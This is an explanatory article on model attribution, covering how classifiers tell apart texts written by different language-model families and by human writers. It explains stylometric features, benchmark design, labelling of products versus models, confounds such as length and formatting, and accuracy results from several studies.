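# Attributing text to language-model families and human writers: why some sources are hard to tell apart

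## What it means to attribute a text to a model family

Model attribution means working out which language model, or which group of related models, produced a text. A language model is a program that writes by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. The best known are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which run chatbots. Model attribution grew out of authorship attribution, in which scholars, police and courts try to identify the writer of an anonymous letter or a disputed essay. Much of its method comes from stylometry, which measures writing style by counting features such as common words.

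In the basic task, a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) receives one text and picks its source from a fixed list of K candidates. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats each candidate family as a set of models, so the GPT set includes GPT-3, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Some model in one of these sets produced the text under a condition g, which covers everything that may have shaped the wording other than the model, including the prompt, the subject area and any material supplied with the prompt. The classifier receives only the text, so it must infer the family from wording that also reflects g.

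Researchers often include human writers in the list of candidate sources. The set is called closed when the true source is certainly on the list, and open when it may be missing. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) observe in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* that most earlier work used closed sets. A closed-set classifier cannot return "none of these", so if its list holds only GPT and Claude, it will label a text from Llama as one of those two.

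### Detection, verification and attribution

*Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, a survey by Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), distinguishes attribution from two related tasks that are easy to confuse with it. Detection means determining only whether a person or a machine wrote a text, while verification means determining whether one suspected author wrote it.

An attribution test that includes human writers contains a detection test. *Whodunit?* (2022) makes this point about TuringBench, a 2021 collection of 200,000 news articles from one human class and 19 text generators, all working from the same article prompts. Merging the 19 generators into one "machine" class turns attribution into detection. It also hides errors, because a classifier that assigns a Claude text to GPT is wrong about the family but still right that a machine wrote it. Detection scores are therefore a poor measure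 of how well anyone can tell the machines apart. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, report 99.8% accuracy on Japanese public comments, but that figure is for separating 100 human texts from 350 machine texts, with seven chatbots grouped as one class.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked large commercial models whether a text came from a person or an AI, and then, as separate questions, which company's model wrote the AI texts and which person wrote the human ones. They gave the models no list of candidates, which makes the task harder than choosing among five names.

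Forensic analysts, researchers who measure AI use, and model developers need different things from attribution. According to Huang and colleagues, forensic analysts already use authorship methods in cases involving threats, fake reviews and murders disguised as suicides, and when the writer is a machine they may need to trace a harmful text to a model or its provider. They usually have a single text and can tolerate few mistakes. Researchers who measure AI use have thousands of texts. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) estimate how much different models have influenced the abstracts of scientific papers, and such work can tolerate an error on one abstract if the overall error rate is known. Developers want to know whether a competitor has trained a model on the outputs of theirs, a practice known as distillation, and they can collect as many texts from the suspect model as they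 like.

### Where a style comes from

Attributing a text to a person relies on the writer's habits. The classic demonstration concerns the *Federalist* papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the United States Constitution. Twelve of them were disputed between Hamilton and Madison. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to settle the question by counting words. An earlier attempt using sentence length had failed because the two men averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words per sentence. Words like "war" were unreliable because their frequency depends on an essay's subject, so Mosteller and Wallace mainly used function words, the grammatical words such as "of", "by" and "upon" that a writer needs whatever the subject.

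"Upon" was the best single word they found for telling Hamilton from Madison. Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words, Madison about once in six thousand. A 2,000-word essay should contain about six uses if Hamilton wrote it and a third of a use if Madison did. If each use falls independently of the others, which is roughly true of "upon" in Hamilton's papers, the chance of finding none is about 0.0025 at Hamilton's rate and 0.72 at Madison's. Its absence therefore favours Madison by nearly 290 to 1. In a 200-word extract, the same absence favours him by less than 2 to 1. The strength of the evidence thus depends heavily on the length of the text, and a classifier does better by combining many such words than by relying on one.

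Mosteller and Wallace combined dozens of words. In one analysis, they chose and weighted the words using about half of the papers of known authorship and checked them on the other half. They concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed papers, which agreed with the historical research of the time, though a later paper, *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers*, asks in its subtitle whether the case is "A Monument Built on Sand?" Two writers can be practically identical on one measure, such as sentence length, and easy to separate on another, so whether a classifier confuses two sources always depends partly on what it counts.

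Attribution methods moved on to machine-learning classifiers and then to neural networks, and machine-generated text entered the field indirectly, as imitations of human authors. In *Assessing the Stylistic Properties of Neurally Generated Text in Authorship Attribution* (2017), Manjavacas, De Gussem and colleagues had neural networks imitate human authors and tested whether standard attribution tools would recognise the author being imitated. They found the neural text fuzzier and harder to attribute than text from older kinds of language model. *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models* (2020) instead treated the generator itself as the thing to identify, and studied the traces that different modelling choices leave in the output.

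In a language model, probabilities play the role that habit plays in a human writer. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program picks one. Two models given the same request assign somewhat different probabilities, and over a few hundred tokens these small differences change how often each word appears. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that the Claude version they tested used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than four rival chatbots did, the same kind of difference that distinguished Hamilton's writing from Madison's.

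Pretraining and later training both shape those probabilities. Sun and colleagues could tell apart models from four families that had gone through only pretraining, the first stage of training on huge collections of text, with 87.3% accuracy against 25% for guessing. Later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and answer in a certain manner, seems to make the families easier to tell apart. Accuracy rose to 96.3% for the instruction-following versions of the same four models, but the two groups answered different prompts, so the gap may not come from training alone. A cleaner experiment started with one pretrained model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and trained one copy on answers from Llama and another on answers from Google's Gemma. A classifier separated the two copies with 98.9% accuracy. Because the copies shared all their pretraining, the difference came from the later training.

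A model's writing also depends on its system prompt, a block of standing instructions that companies usually place before the user's message and that can set tone, length and layout. Such instructions change the style of a text more than they hide which family wrote it. When Sun and colleagues added a request for plain text without lists or bold type to each prompt, accuracy in identifying the four families fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

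The sampling method, the rule by which the program picks a token from the probabilities, leaves some trace in the text, but much less than the model family does. Sun and colleagues generated answers from one Llama model under four common rules, and no two rules could be told apart with more than 59.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Five settings of temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens get chosen, were somewhat easier to tell apart, with 37.9% accuracy where guessing gives 20%.

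### Families, versions and products

A model family consists of the models that one developer releases under one name, such as Claude or Gemini. A version is one release within it, such as Claude Opus 4.6. Desai and colleagues instead use "family" for a narrower group, such as Claude Opus, and call the broader level the "lab". In the same set of answers, their best attributor, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right lab for 59.9% of texts, the right family in this narrower sense for 41.0%, and the exact model for 10.7%. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which level each one scored.

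Relations between models can be finer than a difference in version. Modarres and colleagues arrange their comparisons in steps, from models of different families, to models within a family, to a model and one distilled from it, to a model and a lightly retrained copy.

A product is an app or service that combines a model with a system prompt and perhaps web search. Product names make awkward labels because they don't always identify the underlying model. Zaitsu and colleagues list Microsoft Copilot as a separate source from GPT-4o, yet Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so a classifier that attributes Copilot's text to ChatGPT may be marked wrong despite identifying the right model. The version can be unclear even on a developer's own service. When Geng and colleagues collected text from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the official service offered only its latest models under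 general names, so they relied on the documentation to establish that they had used version 3.2.

### Why human writers form one class

A test with five model families and a human class in effect treats each family as one author and groups many human authors together. Researchers pool the humans because they seldom have enough text from each person to learn a personal style, and because the person who wrote the next text will probably not be in the training data. The label "human" then means little more than that none of the five families wrote the text.

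Stories by a group of human writers usually vary more than stories by any one model. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, compared crowdsourced short stories with stories that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama wrote from the same two prompts. The study used Burrows' Delta, which measures how much two texts differ in their use of the most frequent words in a collection (here, the top 100). It expresses each word's frequency in a text relative to the collection's average and spread, then averages the differences between the two texts. The human stories scattered widely, while each model's stories clustered tightly. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) describes the same pattern in personal narratives, where the human originals were dispersed and rewrites by three models formed compact clusters.

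The rule holds less well for newer models. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), the reviews from Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus and two GPT-5.2 models spread about as widely as the human ones, and only those from Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek 3.2 formed compact groups. The comparison rests on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, which keeps similar texts close together but distorts larger distances, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

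Pooling also changes which classifications count as mistakes. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) separates student writing from expert writing, as well as from machine text. Five of the eight errors it describes are student reports that the classifier labeled as expert writing. If both groups shared one human label, those five would no longer count as errors, even though the classifier would be no better at recognizing anyone's style.

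### Reading the errors

Researchers use a confusion matrix to see which sources a classifier mixes up. This is a table with a row for each true source and a column for each answer the classifier gives. Here is an invented example with ten texts from each of three sources.

| True source | Assigned to A | Assigned to B | Assigned to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Family B | 4 | 6 | 0 |
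| Humans | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Recall, read along a row, is the share of texts from a source that the classifier assigned to that source. It is nine out of ten for A and six out of ten for B. Precision, read down a column, is the share of texts assigned to a source that really came from it. The classifier answered "A" thirteen times and was right nine times, and it answered "B" seven times and was right six times. So B has lower recall but higher precision than A, and A's recall is high partly because the classifier answers "A" so often. These differences are not visible in the overall accuracy of 25 out of 30.

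Results from real tests differ far more than those in this toy example. One of Sun and colleagues' classifiers separates five families almost perfectly, while Geng and colleagues' classifiers score about 60% on four, even though having fewer candidates should make the task easier. Results can vary even more within a single test. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 labs. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35.1% of the texts from the other eight. This could be because those eight labs trained their models on the big three's outputs or because Claude Fable 5.2 is less familiar with their models, and recall alone can't show which.

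## Choosing the candidate sources and collecting comparable texts

A classifier can only choose among the labels it is given, so building a test starts with deciding what counts as one source. A label can stand for a model family, a single version or a product. This choice determines which confusions the test can show, because mixing up two models that share a label doesn't count as an error. When Zaitsu and colleagues mapped the style of Japanese public comments in 2025, they labelled two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, separately, and the two sets of texts overlapped on the map. Mistaking o1 for GPT-4o would be an error under those labels, but not if both models were labelled ChatGPT.

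### Families and versions

Identifying the exact model gets harder as companies release more of them. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *AICD Bench* for labelling by model family. Their samples are program code, but the same reasoning applies to prose. They label Gemini and Gemma separately, although Google makes both. Labelling by developer would have hidden any confusion between the two.

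Ko and colleagues also used family labels in MAABench, a collection of texts they built in 2026 for testing attribution methods. It covers five families, with four versions of each. Each family's oldest version supplies the training texts, and the three later ones appear only in tests.

| Family | Training version | Later versions, used only for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Terra |
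| Claude | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash |
| Mistral | Small 2501 | Small 3.1, Small 3.2, Small 2603 |
| Llama | 3 (70B) | 3.1 (70B), 3.3 (70B), 4 Scout |

MAABench labels its texts by model family, but its "Claude" texts come from Opus, Anthropic's large model, and its "Gemini" texts come from Flash, one of Google's lighter ones. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a classifier would recognise Claude Haiku or Gemini Pro. Some of the difference between its Claude and Gemini texts may also come from model size rather than developer.

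### Products that run another company's model

Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed up the 2025 study with *Detecting “large language models fingerprint” for Japanese texts generated by six LLMs*, in which they tried to tell apart texts from ChatGPT (GPT-5), Claude 3.5, Gemini, Llama 3.1, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. They generated new texts only for ChatGPT. They reused the other five sets from the earlier study, which date from December 2024, so the relevant models for Copilot and Perplexity are the ones those services were running that month.

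Copilot has kept its name through several changes of model. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Copilot Now Using GPT-4 Turbo* (2024), the free version switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo in March 2024, though paying users could switch back. Microsoft moved Copilot to GPT-4o later that year, so GPT-4o is the most likely source of the December texts. By October 2025, according to Microsoft's *What’s new with GPT-5 in Copilot* (2025), Copilot was running GPT-5 and automatically choosing a model for each task. The 2025 study labelled GPT-4o as a separate source, so its Copilot and GPT-4o texts probably came from the same model. The follow-up removed that overlap by replacing GPT-4o and o1 with GPT-5.

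The model behind Perplexity, an AI search service, is harder to identify. The default was a model the company had tuned for quick searches, according to Gomez's help page *What is Perplexity’s default language model*, which doesn't name it. Paying users could instead choose GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Perplexity's own Sonar models, which the company made by training Meta's Llama further. TestingCatalog's *New Perplexity Pro Sonar Huge model leverages LLAMA 3.1 405b* traces two of the Sonar models to versions of Llama 3.1, and The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches new ultra-fast AI search model Sonar* traces a later one to Llama 3.3. A text labelled "Perplexity" could therefore have come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a close relative of Llama 3.1, all of which had their own labels in the 2025 study. Zaitsu and colleagues used the standard interfaces at default settings, so the default model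 is the best guess, but they don't name the model behind either product.

The choice of labels can greatly change a classifier's measured recall. Suppose Copilot and ChatGPT both run GPT-4o, and a classifier recognises GPT-4o's writing every time but can't tell the two products apart. Given 50 texts from each, it has to guess between them and gets about 25 of each right, a recall of 50%. If the researcher merges the two labels, recall rises to 100%, although the classifier is no better.

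Merging a service with its underlying model is not always right. Microsoft's instructions and extra training may give Copilot a recognisable style. An investigator who wants to know which company holds a user's records also needs the name of the service, while someone studying how models write needs the name of the model.

A label that covers several developers' models causes the opposite problem. DuckDuckGo's *What AI chat models are available?* lists models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Google's Gemma, on its chat service, Duck.ai. A "Duck.ai" class would therefore have no single style for a classifier to learn. Researchers who use a chat product should at least record the date, the subscription plan and the model selected. Ko and colleagues avoided this problem by requesting specific versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini through the developers' APIs and running Mistral and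 Llama on their own machines.

### The same request for every source

If the Claude texts in a test came from a programming forum and the GPT texts from a recipe site, a classifier could score well by distinguishing programming from cooking. Giving every source the same prompts prevents this.

Ko and colleagues began with human texts of six kinds: news articles, encyclopedia articles, abstracts of research papers, product reviews, patents and questions from online forums. From each text they took a few descriptive details, such as the headline of a news article or the product, category and rating of a review. They prompted all five families with these details but not the original text. Each prompt therefore produced five machine texts of the same kind and on the same subject as the original, which served as the matching human text.

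Along with the details, the models received standing instructions to write 90 to 220 words of continuous prose, without headings, lists, or opening or closing remarks. They were to write on any subject without declining, and to invent any names, places and figures they needed instead of leaving blanks. Each rule removes a possible giveaway. Without them, a family that often used bullet points or refused requests would be easy to recognise whatever its prose was like.

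The ban on formatting removes useful evidence, because a tendency to use headings is part of how a model family writes, and an analyst trying to attribute a real chatbot answer would want to use it. Whether to allow formatting depends on the purpose of the test. A study of wording should exclude it, but a tool for attributing chatbot answers in their original layout should probably be trained on text that includes it.

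In the Japanese studies, Zaitsu and colleagues put realistic prompts ahead of controlled conditions. Each prompt contained only a role, such as "general citizen", and the title of a public comment. They argued that somebody trying to sway a policy with AI-written comments would probably use a short prompt and the default settings. The resulting texts resemble what a ministry might receive, but they also reflect each product's hidden instructions, its usual answer length and, possibly, its web searches. A classifier trained on these texts therefore learns to recognise the product as it was in the month they were collected.

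Even with identical prompts, some differences remain in how models generate text. Ko and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 for every model, but they could only turn reasoning (the working-out some models do before answering) off or down to the lowest level each model allowed.

### Missing texts and unequal classes

Some answers are too short, too long or empty, and discarding them can make a text's subject a clue to its source again. If one family refused most requests about weapons and only its failed answers were discarded, a classifier could learn that a text about weapons was probably not by that family.

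Ko and colleagues therefore kept a prompt only if all five families produced an acceptable answer within three attempts. An answer had to fall roughly within the word limit, and at least half of its tokens had to be alphabetic. They still kept 29,952 of the 30,000 training prompts, and 1,441 of the 1,500 in their hardest test, where new model versions wrote new kinds of text.

The filter checks length and characters but not content, so it would reject a one-line refusal but accept a 100-word refusal or an article with a forbidden heading.

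Keeping or dropping whole prompts also makes the classes equal in size. MAABench has 45,704 texts from each family, 228,520 machine texts in total. When classes are unequal, a classifier can do well by favouring the largest one. In the 2025 Japanese study, which had 350 machine texts and 100 human ones, always answering "machine" would have been right 78% of the time. Zaitsu and colleagues repeated the test with 100 of each and found that performance was still good.

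Human texts are harder to balance. MAABench has 35,443 of them, one for each prompt, so its training set contains five machine texts for every human one. This ratio doesn't affect attribution among the five families, because Ko and colleagues used the human texts only for detection. Their attribution results therefore can't show any confusion between, say, Claude and human writers.

### The length gap that remains

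Asking for 90 to 220 words did not make the families write equally long texts.

| Source | Average words | Range covering the middle 90% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 198.8 | 180–218 |
| GPT | 194.5 | 155–218 |
| Gemini | 192.5 | 162–226 |
| Llama | 175.9 | 147–214 |
| Humans | 166.9 | 96–217 |
| Mistral | 161.8 | 114–215 |

Claude's texts are on average 23% longer than Mistral's. Half of Mistral's texts have 161 words or fewer, but only about one in twenty of Claude's has fewer than 180. Given a 160-word text from one of the two, a classifier could pick Mistral with some confidence from its length alone. Length is much less useful for separating Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose averages are within seven words of one another, so it can't be the main reason the best classifiers get more than 99% of the ordinary MAABench test right.

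The gap is wider in the Japanese texts, where Perplexity averages 1,137 characters and Claude 711. Zaitsu and colleagues divided each count by the total number of features in the text to adjust for length. This keeps long texts from scoring higher on every feature, but a word that appears once still makes up a larger share of a short text than of a long one, so length can still slightly affect the results.

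Cutting every text to the same number of words would remove length as a clue, but a 90-word limit would discard more than half of the average Claude text, including its ending. A simpler check is to train a second classifier on word count alone. With five equal classes, guessing gives 20% accuracy, and anything above that measures how much length reveals on its own.

### Keeping answers to one prompt together

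Researchers train a classifier on one part of the collection and test it on another. Ko and colleagues split the collection by prompt, so all the texts for one headline, including the human original, were in the same part.

Randomly assigning individual texts to the training and test sets is riskier. If each family answers every prompt five times, a GPT article in the test set about a flood would usually have near-copies in the training set, also written by GPT about the same flood. The classifier could match them by their details, so its score would be a poor measure of how well it would do on a new subject.

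If each source writes only one text per title, the leak can lower the score instead of raising it. The 2026 Japanese study used leave-one-out testing, which means training on 299 of the 300 texts, testing on the remaining one, and repeating this for every text. When Gemini's comment on telework security was left out, the training set still contained the other five sources' comments on that subject. A classifier that relied on subject would have tended to choose one of those five sources, which would lower the score. The effect was probably small, because Zaitsu and colleagues counted function words and grammatical patterns, which depend little on subject. Leaving out all six comments on a title at once would have removed it.

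The choice of prompts also determines what a comparison between two tests can show. For the later model versions, Ko and colleagues reused the prompts from the ordinary test, so a drop in accuracy must come almost entirely from the change of version. For the test on new kinds of text, they kept patents and forum questions out of training, but they also changed the standing instructions, telling the models to write as a patent specialist or a member of an online forum. Either change could explain a drop in accuracy on that test.

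### How a faulty comparison gives itself away

A researcher can often tell from a classifier's errors, though not from a high score, whether it has learned a family's style or a flaw in the collection. If the classifier relies on length, it will tend to attribute Claude's unusually short texts to Mistral and Mistral's longest ones to Claude. If it relies on headings or bullet points, recall for one source will drop sharply once the researcher strips the formatting from the test texts. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, so the researcher can find most of them with a simple search and rescore the test without them. The classifier is probably relying on subject if the words it weights most heavily are names or technical terms, or if its accuracy collapses on a kind of text missing from training.

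The human class needs a separate check because prompt matching works less well for people. In MAABench, a journalist's article contains real names and events, while the models received only the headline and instructions to invent the rest. A classifier that can distinguish real politicians and football clubs from invented ones might use that to identify the human version. This wouldn't help it tell GPT from Claude, but it could make human writing seem easier to recognise than it is.

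Some texts labelled as human may also have been written by a chatbot. Huang and colleagues recommend using human writing from before language models were widely used, and give the releases of GPT-3 in June 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022 as reference points. The Wikipedia articles in MAABench come from a copy made in November 2023. Ko and colleagues say they applied date limits where they could, which reduces this risk but doesn't rule it out.

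### One human class or several

Most tests put all human writers under one label, but Huang and colleagues also describe a test with seven human classes and three language-model classes. A single human label works well for testing whether any of the listed models wrote a text. Separate classes make sense when the aim is to identify particular people, or when an average might hide a group whose writing the classifier often mistakes for a machine's, such as students or people writing in a second language.

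Researchers have to decide how to group the human writers before collecting texts. Many collections of human and machine text don't record who wrote each human text, as Huang and colleagues point out, so the writers can't be grouped afterwards. The groups also need to write the same kind of text. In MAABench the journalists wrote only news and the scientists only abstracts, so a classifier could separate the two just by recognising abstracts. Texts by one person, like answers to one prompt, belong on the same side of the split. Otherwise the classifier may learn to recognise individuals instead of their groups.

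Splitting the human writers into groups also leaves fewer texts in each group. A researcher who divides 350 human texts evenly among seven groups has 50 per group, which may be too few to show how much the writers in each group vary. A sensible compromise is to train with a single human label but record each writer's group and report each group's error rate separately.

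## Choosing features and a classifier

A classifier works with numbers, so the researcher must first turn each text into a set of measurements, called features. The classifier then learns from the training texts which values go with which source.

Most attribution methods use one or more of four kinds of evidence: counts of grammatical words and patterns, short sequences of words or letters, text embeddings, and the probabilities that another language model assigns to the text. Each captures different information about the text.

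### Grammatical words and patterns

Three of the eight words in that sentence are function words: "the", "is" and "and". A researcher uses the rate of each function word per thousand words as a feature.

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared people's college essays and Wikipedia entries with texts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics. They kept the 27 most frequent words in the whole collection, all function words, and stopped there because words that depend on the topic, such as "life", begin to appear at about thirtieth place. They then looked for words whose rates rise and fall together and combined them into a few scores. These scores separated the human texts from ChatGPT's, which generally had fewer function words but stood out for their use of "and".

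Part-of-speech tags record the grammar of a text without its words. A tagging program would turn the example into "adverb, determiner, adjective, noun, verb, adjective, conjunction, adjective", and the researcher would count pairs and triples of neighbouring tags. "Overall, the old house is cold and damp" produces the same tags, so the topic no longer affects the counts. The tags also omit the word "overall", and the writer's choice of it may be useful evidence. Dentella and colleagues found that ChatGPT's texts contained many nouns with adjectives in front of them and many phrases joined by "and", which helps explain the function-word result.

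Grammar alone often isn't enough to identify who or what wrote a text. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate language model on the writing of each of eight human authors. With every word replaced by its part-of-speech tag, the models reliably learned a distinctive style for only three of the eight. Function words and content words both carried information about the author. Zaitsu and Jin's *Distinguishing ChatGPT(-3.5, -4)-generated and human-written papers through Japanese stylometric analysis* (2023) found that some human and GPT papers overlapped when compared only on pairs of part-of-speech tags, but that the two groups separated completely when all the study's style measures were combined.

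Classifiers still make many errors when given more grammatical features. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an experiment with 66 of them, including participial clauses and nouns formed from verbs or adjectives. The classifier chose among human writers and six language models and was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. The models included GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o Mini and three versions of Llama, so similarities between related models may account for some of the errors.

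### Sequences of words and letters

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive items. The word pairs in the bridge sentence include "overall the" and "new bridge", and its four-letter sequences include "over", "vera" and "eral". Word sequences capture favourite phrases, while character sequences also capture word endings and any punctuation the researcher leaves in.

Researchers usually weight n-grams by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which favours those that are common in one text but rare in the collection. In its simplest form, the weight is:

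uses in this text × ln(number of texts ÷ number of texts that contain the n-gram)

Suppose a collection has 1,000 texts, 50 of which contain "overall". The natural logarithm of 1,000 ÷ 50 is about 3, so a text that uses "overall" twice gets a weight of about 6 for it. Every text contains "the", and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so "the" gets no weight however often it appears. Ignoring "the" would discard useful evidence, since Sun and colleagues found that Claude's low use of the word was one of the differences. Standard software therefore adds one to the logarithm, which keeps common words in the comparison.

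In tests for *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for representations of writing style, the best features were sequences of three to five characters, single words and word pairs. Shorter character sequences are so common in every text that they add more noise than information.

Logistic regression is a simple classifier for such features. It learns a weight for each feature and source. To classify a text, it multiplies the text's features by each source's weights, adds up the results, and picks the source with the highest total. Sun and colleagues trained one on the single words and word pairs in texts from five 2024 chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. It identified the right model for 85.5% of the texts, compared with 20% for random guessing.

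One advantage of this method is that a researcher can read the weights. "Such as", "certainly" and "overall" were among the strongest signs of ChatGPT, while "here", "according to" and "based on" pointed to Claude. The first word of the bridge sentence would therefore suggest ChatGPT, though one word is very weak evidence.

McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, used word, character and part-of-speech sequences together as features for a gradient-boosting classifier, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. On a collection of essays, its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were 0.94 for ChatGPT, 0.92 for Claude and 0.88 for human writers. Logistic regression and other classifiers gave similar results in early experiments, so the features probably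 mattered more than the choice of classifier.

### Text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a neural network uses to represent a text. Similar texts get similar lists. The sentence "In short, this recent crossing costs little and poses no danger" shares only the word "and" with the bridge sentence, but their embeddings should be fairly close. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, so it is hard to tell why a classifier that uses them chose one source over another.

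A researcher can keep the embedding network frozen (unchanged) and train only a simple classifier on its output, or can also fine-tune the network so that texts from different sources get more distinct embeddings.

For their main experiment, Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of the five chat models to the same prompts. They fine-tuned LLM2vec, an embedding network made from a language model, on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 85.5% for TF-IDF with logistic regression. Older networks were less accurate than LLM2vec; BERT, from 2018, reached 91.1%.

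More complex features don't always improve accuracy much. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, plain word counts, TF-IDF weights and a style embedding all gave about 87% accuracy.

To find out what the classifier was using, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| Version of the answers | Accuracy on five chat models |
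|---|---|
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting marks only, with the rest replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

A classifier can do well even when a text's words are shuffled or the text is paraphrased, because the text contains several clues to its source. If removing a feature lowers performance only slightly, the feature may still be important, because the classifier may be relying on another clue instead.

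Sun and colleagues take the results for paraphrased and translated text as evidence that meaning matters more than exact word choice. But a paraphrase can also preserve the order of the points, the amount of detail and some of the layout. Accuracy was far lower on one-paragraph summaries, which lose much of that structure. The classifier may therefore be identifying paraphrased text partly by how a model organises an answer.

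Stock openings are also useful clues. The classifier could identify the chat model about half the time from only the first token of an answer. ChatGPT, for example, often began with "certainly". Accuracy rose as the classifier processed more of the answer, but only slightly after the first 256 tokens.

### Eight families, with the clues removed

In October 2026, Modarres and colleagues compared different kinds of features on the same texts. They gave 799 open-ended prompts to one model from each of eight families: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Guessing among eight equally common sources would be right 12.5% of the time.

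They measured each answer in four ways:

- **Behavioural:** 25 measures of length, layout, punctuation and repetition, such as the number of headings or commas.
- **Stylometric:** 17 measures of vocabulary and grammar, such as the share of function words, together with part-of-speech sequences.
- **Lexical:** TF-IDF weights for single words, word pairs and sequences of three to five characters, up to 10,000 features in all.
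- **Semantic:** a frozen embedding of 1,536 numbers from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

A fifth feature set combined the other four. For each set, the researchers trained a logistic regression on answers to four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest. They held out a different fifth each time until they had tested every answer once.

Next they cut words from the beginning and end of the answers (15 from each end in answers of more than 50 words). From these shortened answers they removed the formatting, and then the capitals and punctuation. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the full original answers, then applied all the same cuts and removals to the paraphrases.

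| Version of the answers | Behavioural | Stylometric | Lexical | Semantic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Beginning and end cut | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
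| Paraphrased, then all of the above removed | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

On the original answers, words and short character sequences provided most of the usable evidence. Adding the other three groups of features raised accuracy by only 1.3 points.

The lexical features also remained useful without formatting or punctuation, with 67.8% accuracy. The accuracy of the behavioural features halved because the alterations removed most of what those features measure. Length and repetition could still be measured, which may be why accuracy stayed above chance.

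Paraphrasing, by contrast, lowered lexical accuracy by 12 points but behavioural accuracy by only about four. The instructions explain much of this difference, because they required GPT-4o mini to keep the organisation of paragraphs and lists and stay close to the original length. A human editor who also reorganised the answers might have removed more of the behavioural evidence.

Even after both kinds of alteration, the classifier identified the right model 55.9% of the time using the combined features, more than four times the rate for guessing. Wording, grammar and organisation therefore all provide evidence of the source, with wording the most useful to this classifier. GPT-4o mini may also have added some of its own style to every paraphrase, which would make the eight sources more alike than their content alone would.

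Removing formatting, capitals and punctuation hardly changes an answer's meaning, yet semantic accuracy dropped from 60.8% after the first cuts to 50.9%. The embedding is meant mainly to capture meaning, but Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that it also records style and structure, so the semantic results need some care in interpretation.

Subtracting the average embedding of all eight answers to a prompt from each answer's embedding raised accuracy from 66.0% to 83.8%. This removed what the answers had in common, much of it the subject, which shows that the subject had obscured differences between the models. The method isn't practical for a single anonymous text, because it needs answers from every candidate to the same prompt.

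Some of the gap between lexical and behavioural features came from the classifier. When Modarres and colleagues replaced logistic regression with a small neural network, behavioural accuracy on the original answers rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, while lexical accuracy stayed at about 80%. Logistic regression adds up the effects of separate features, whereas a neural network can also learn combinations, such as headings that indicate a particular source only in short answers.

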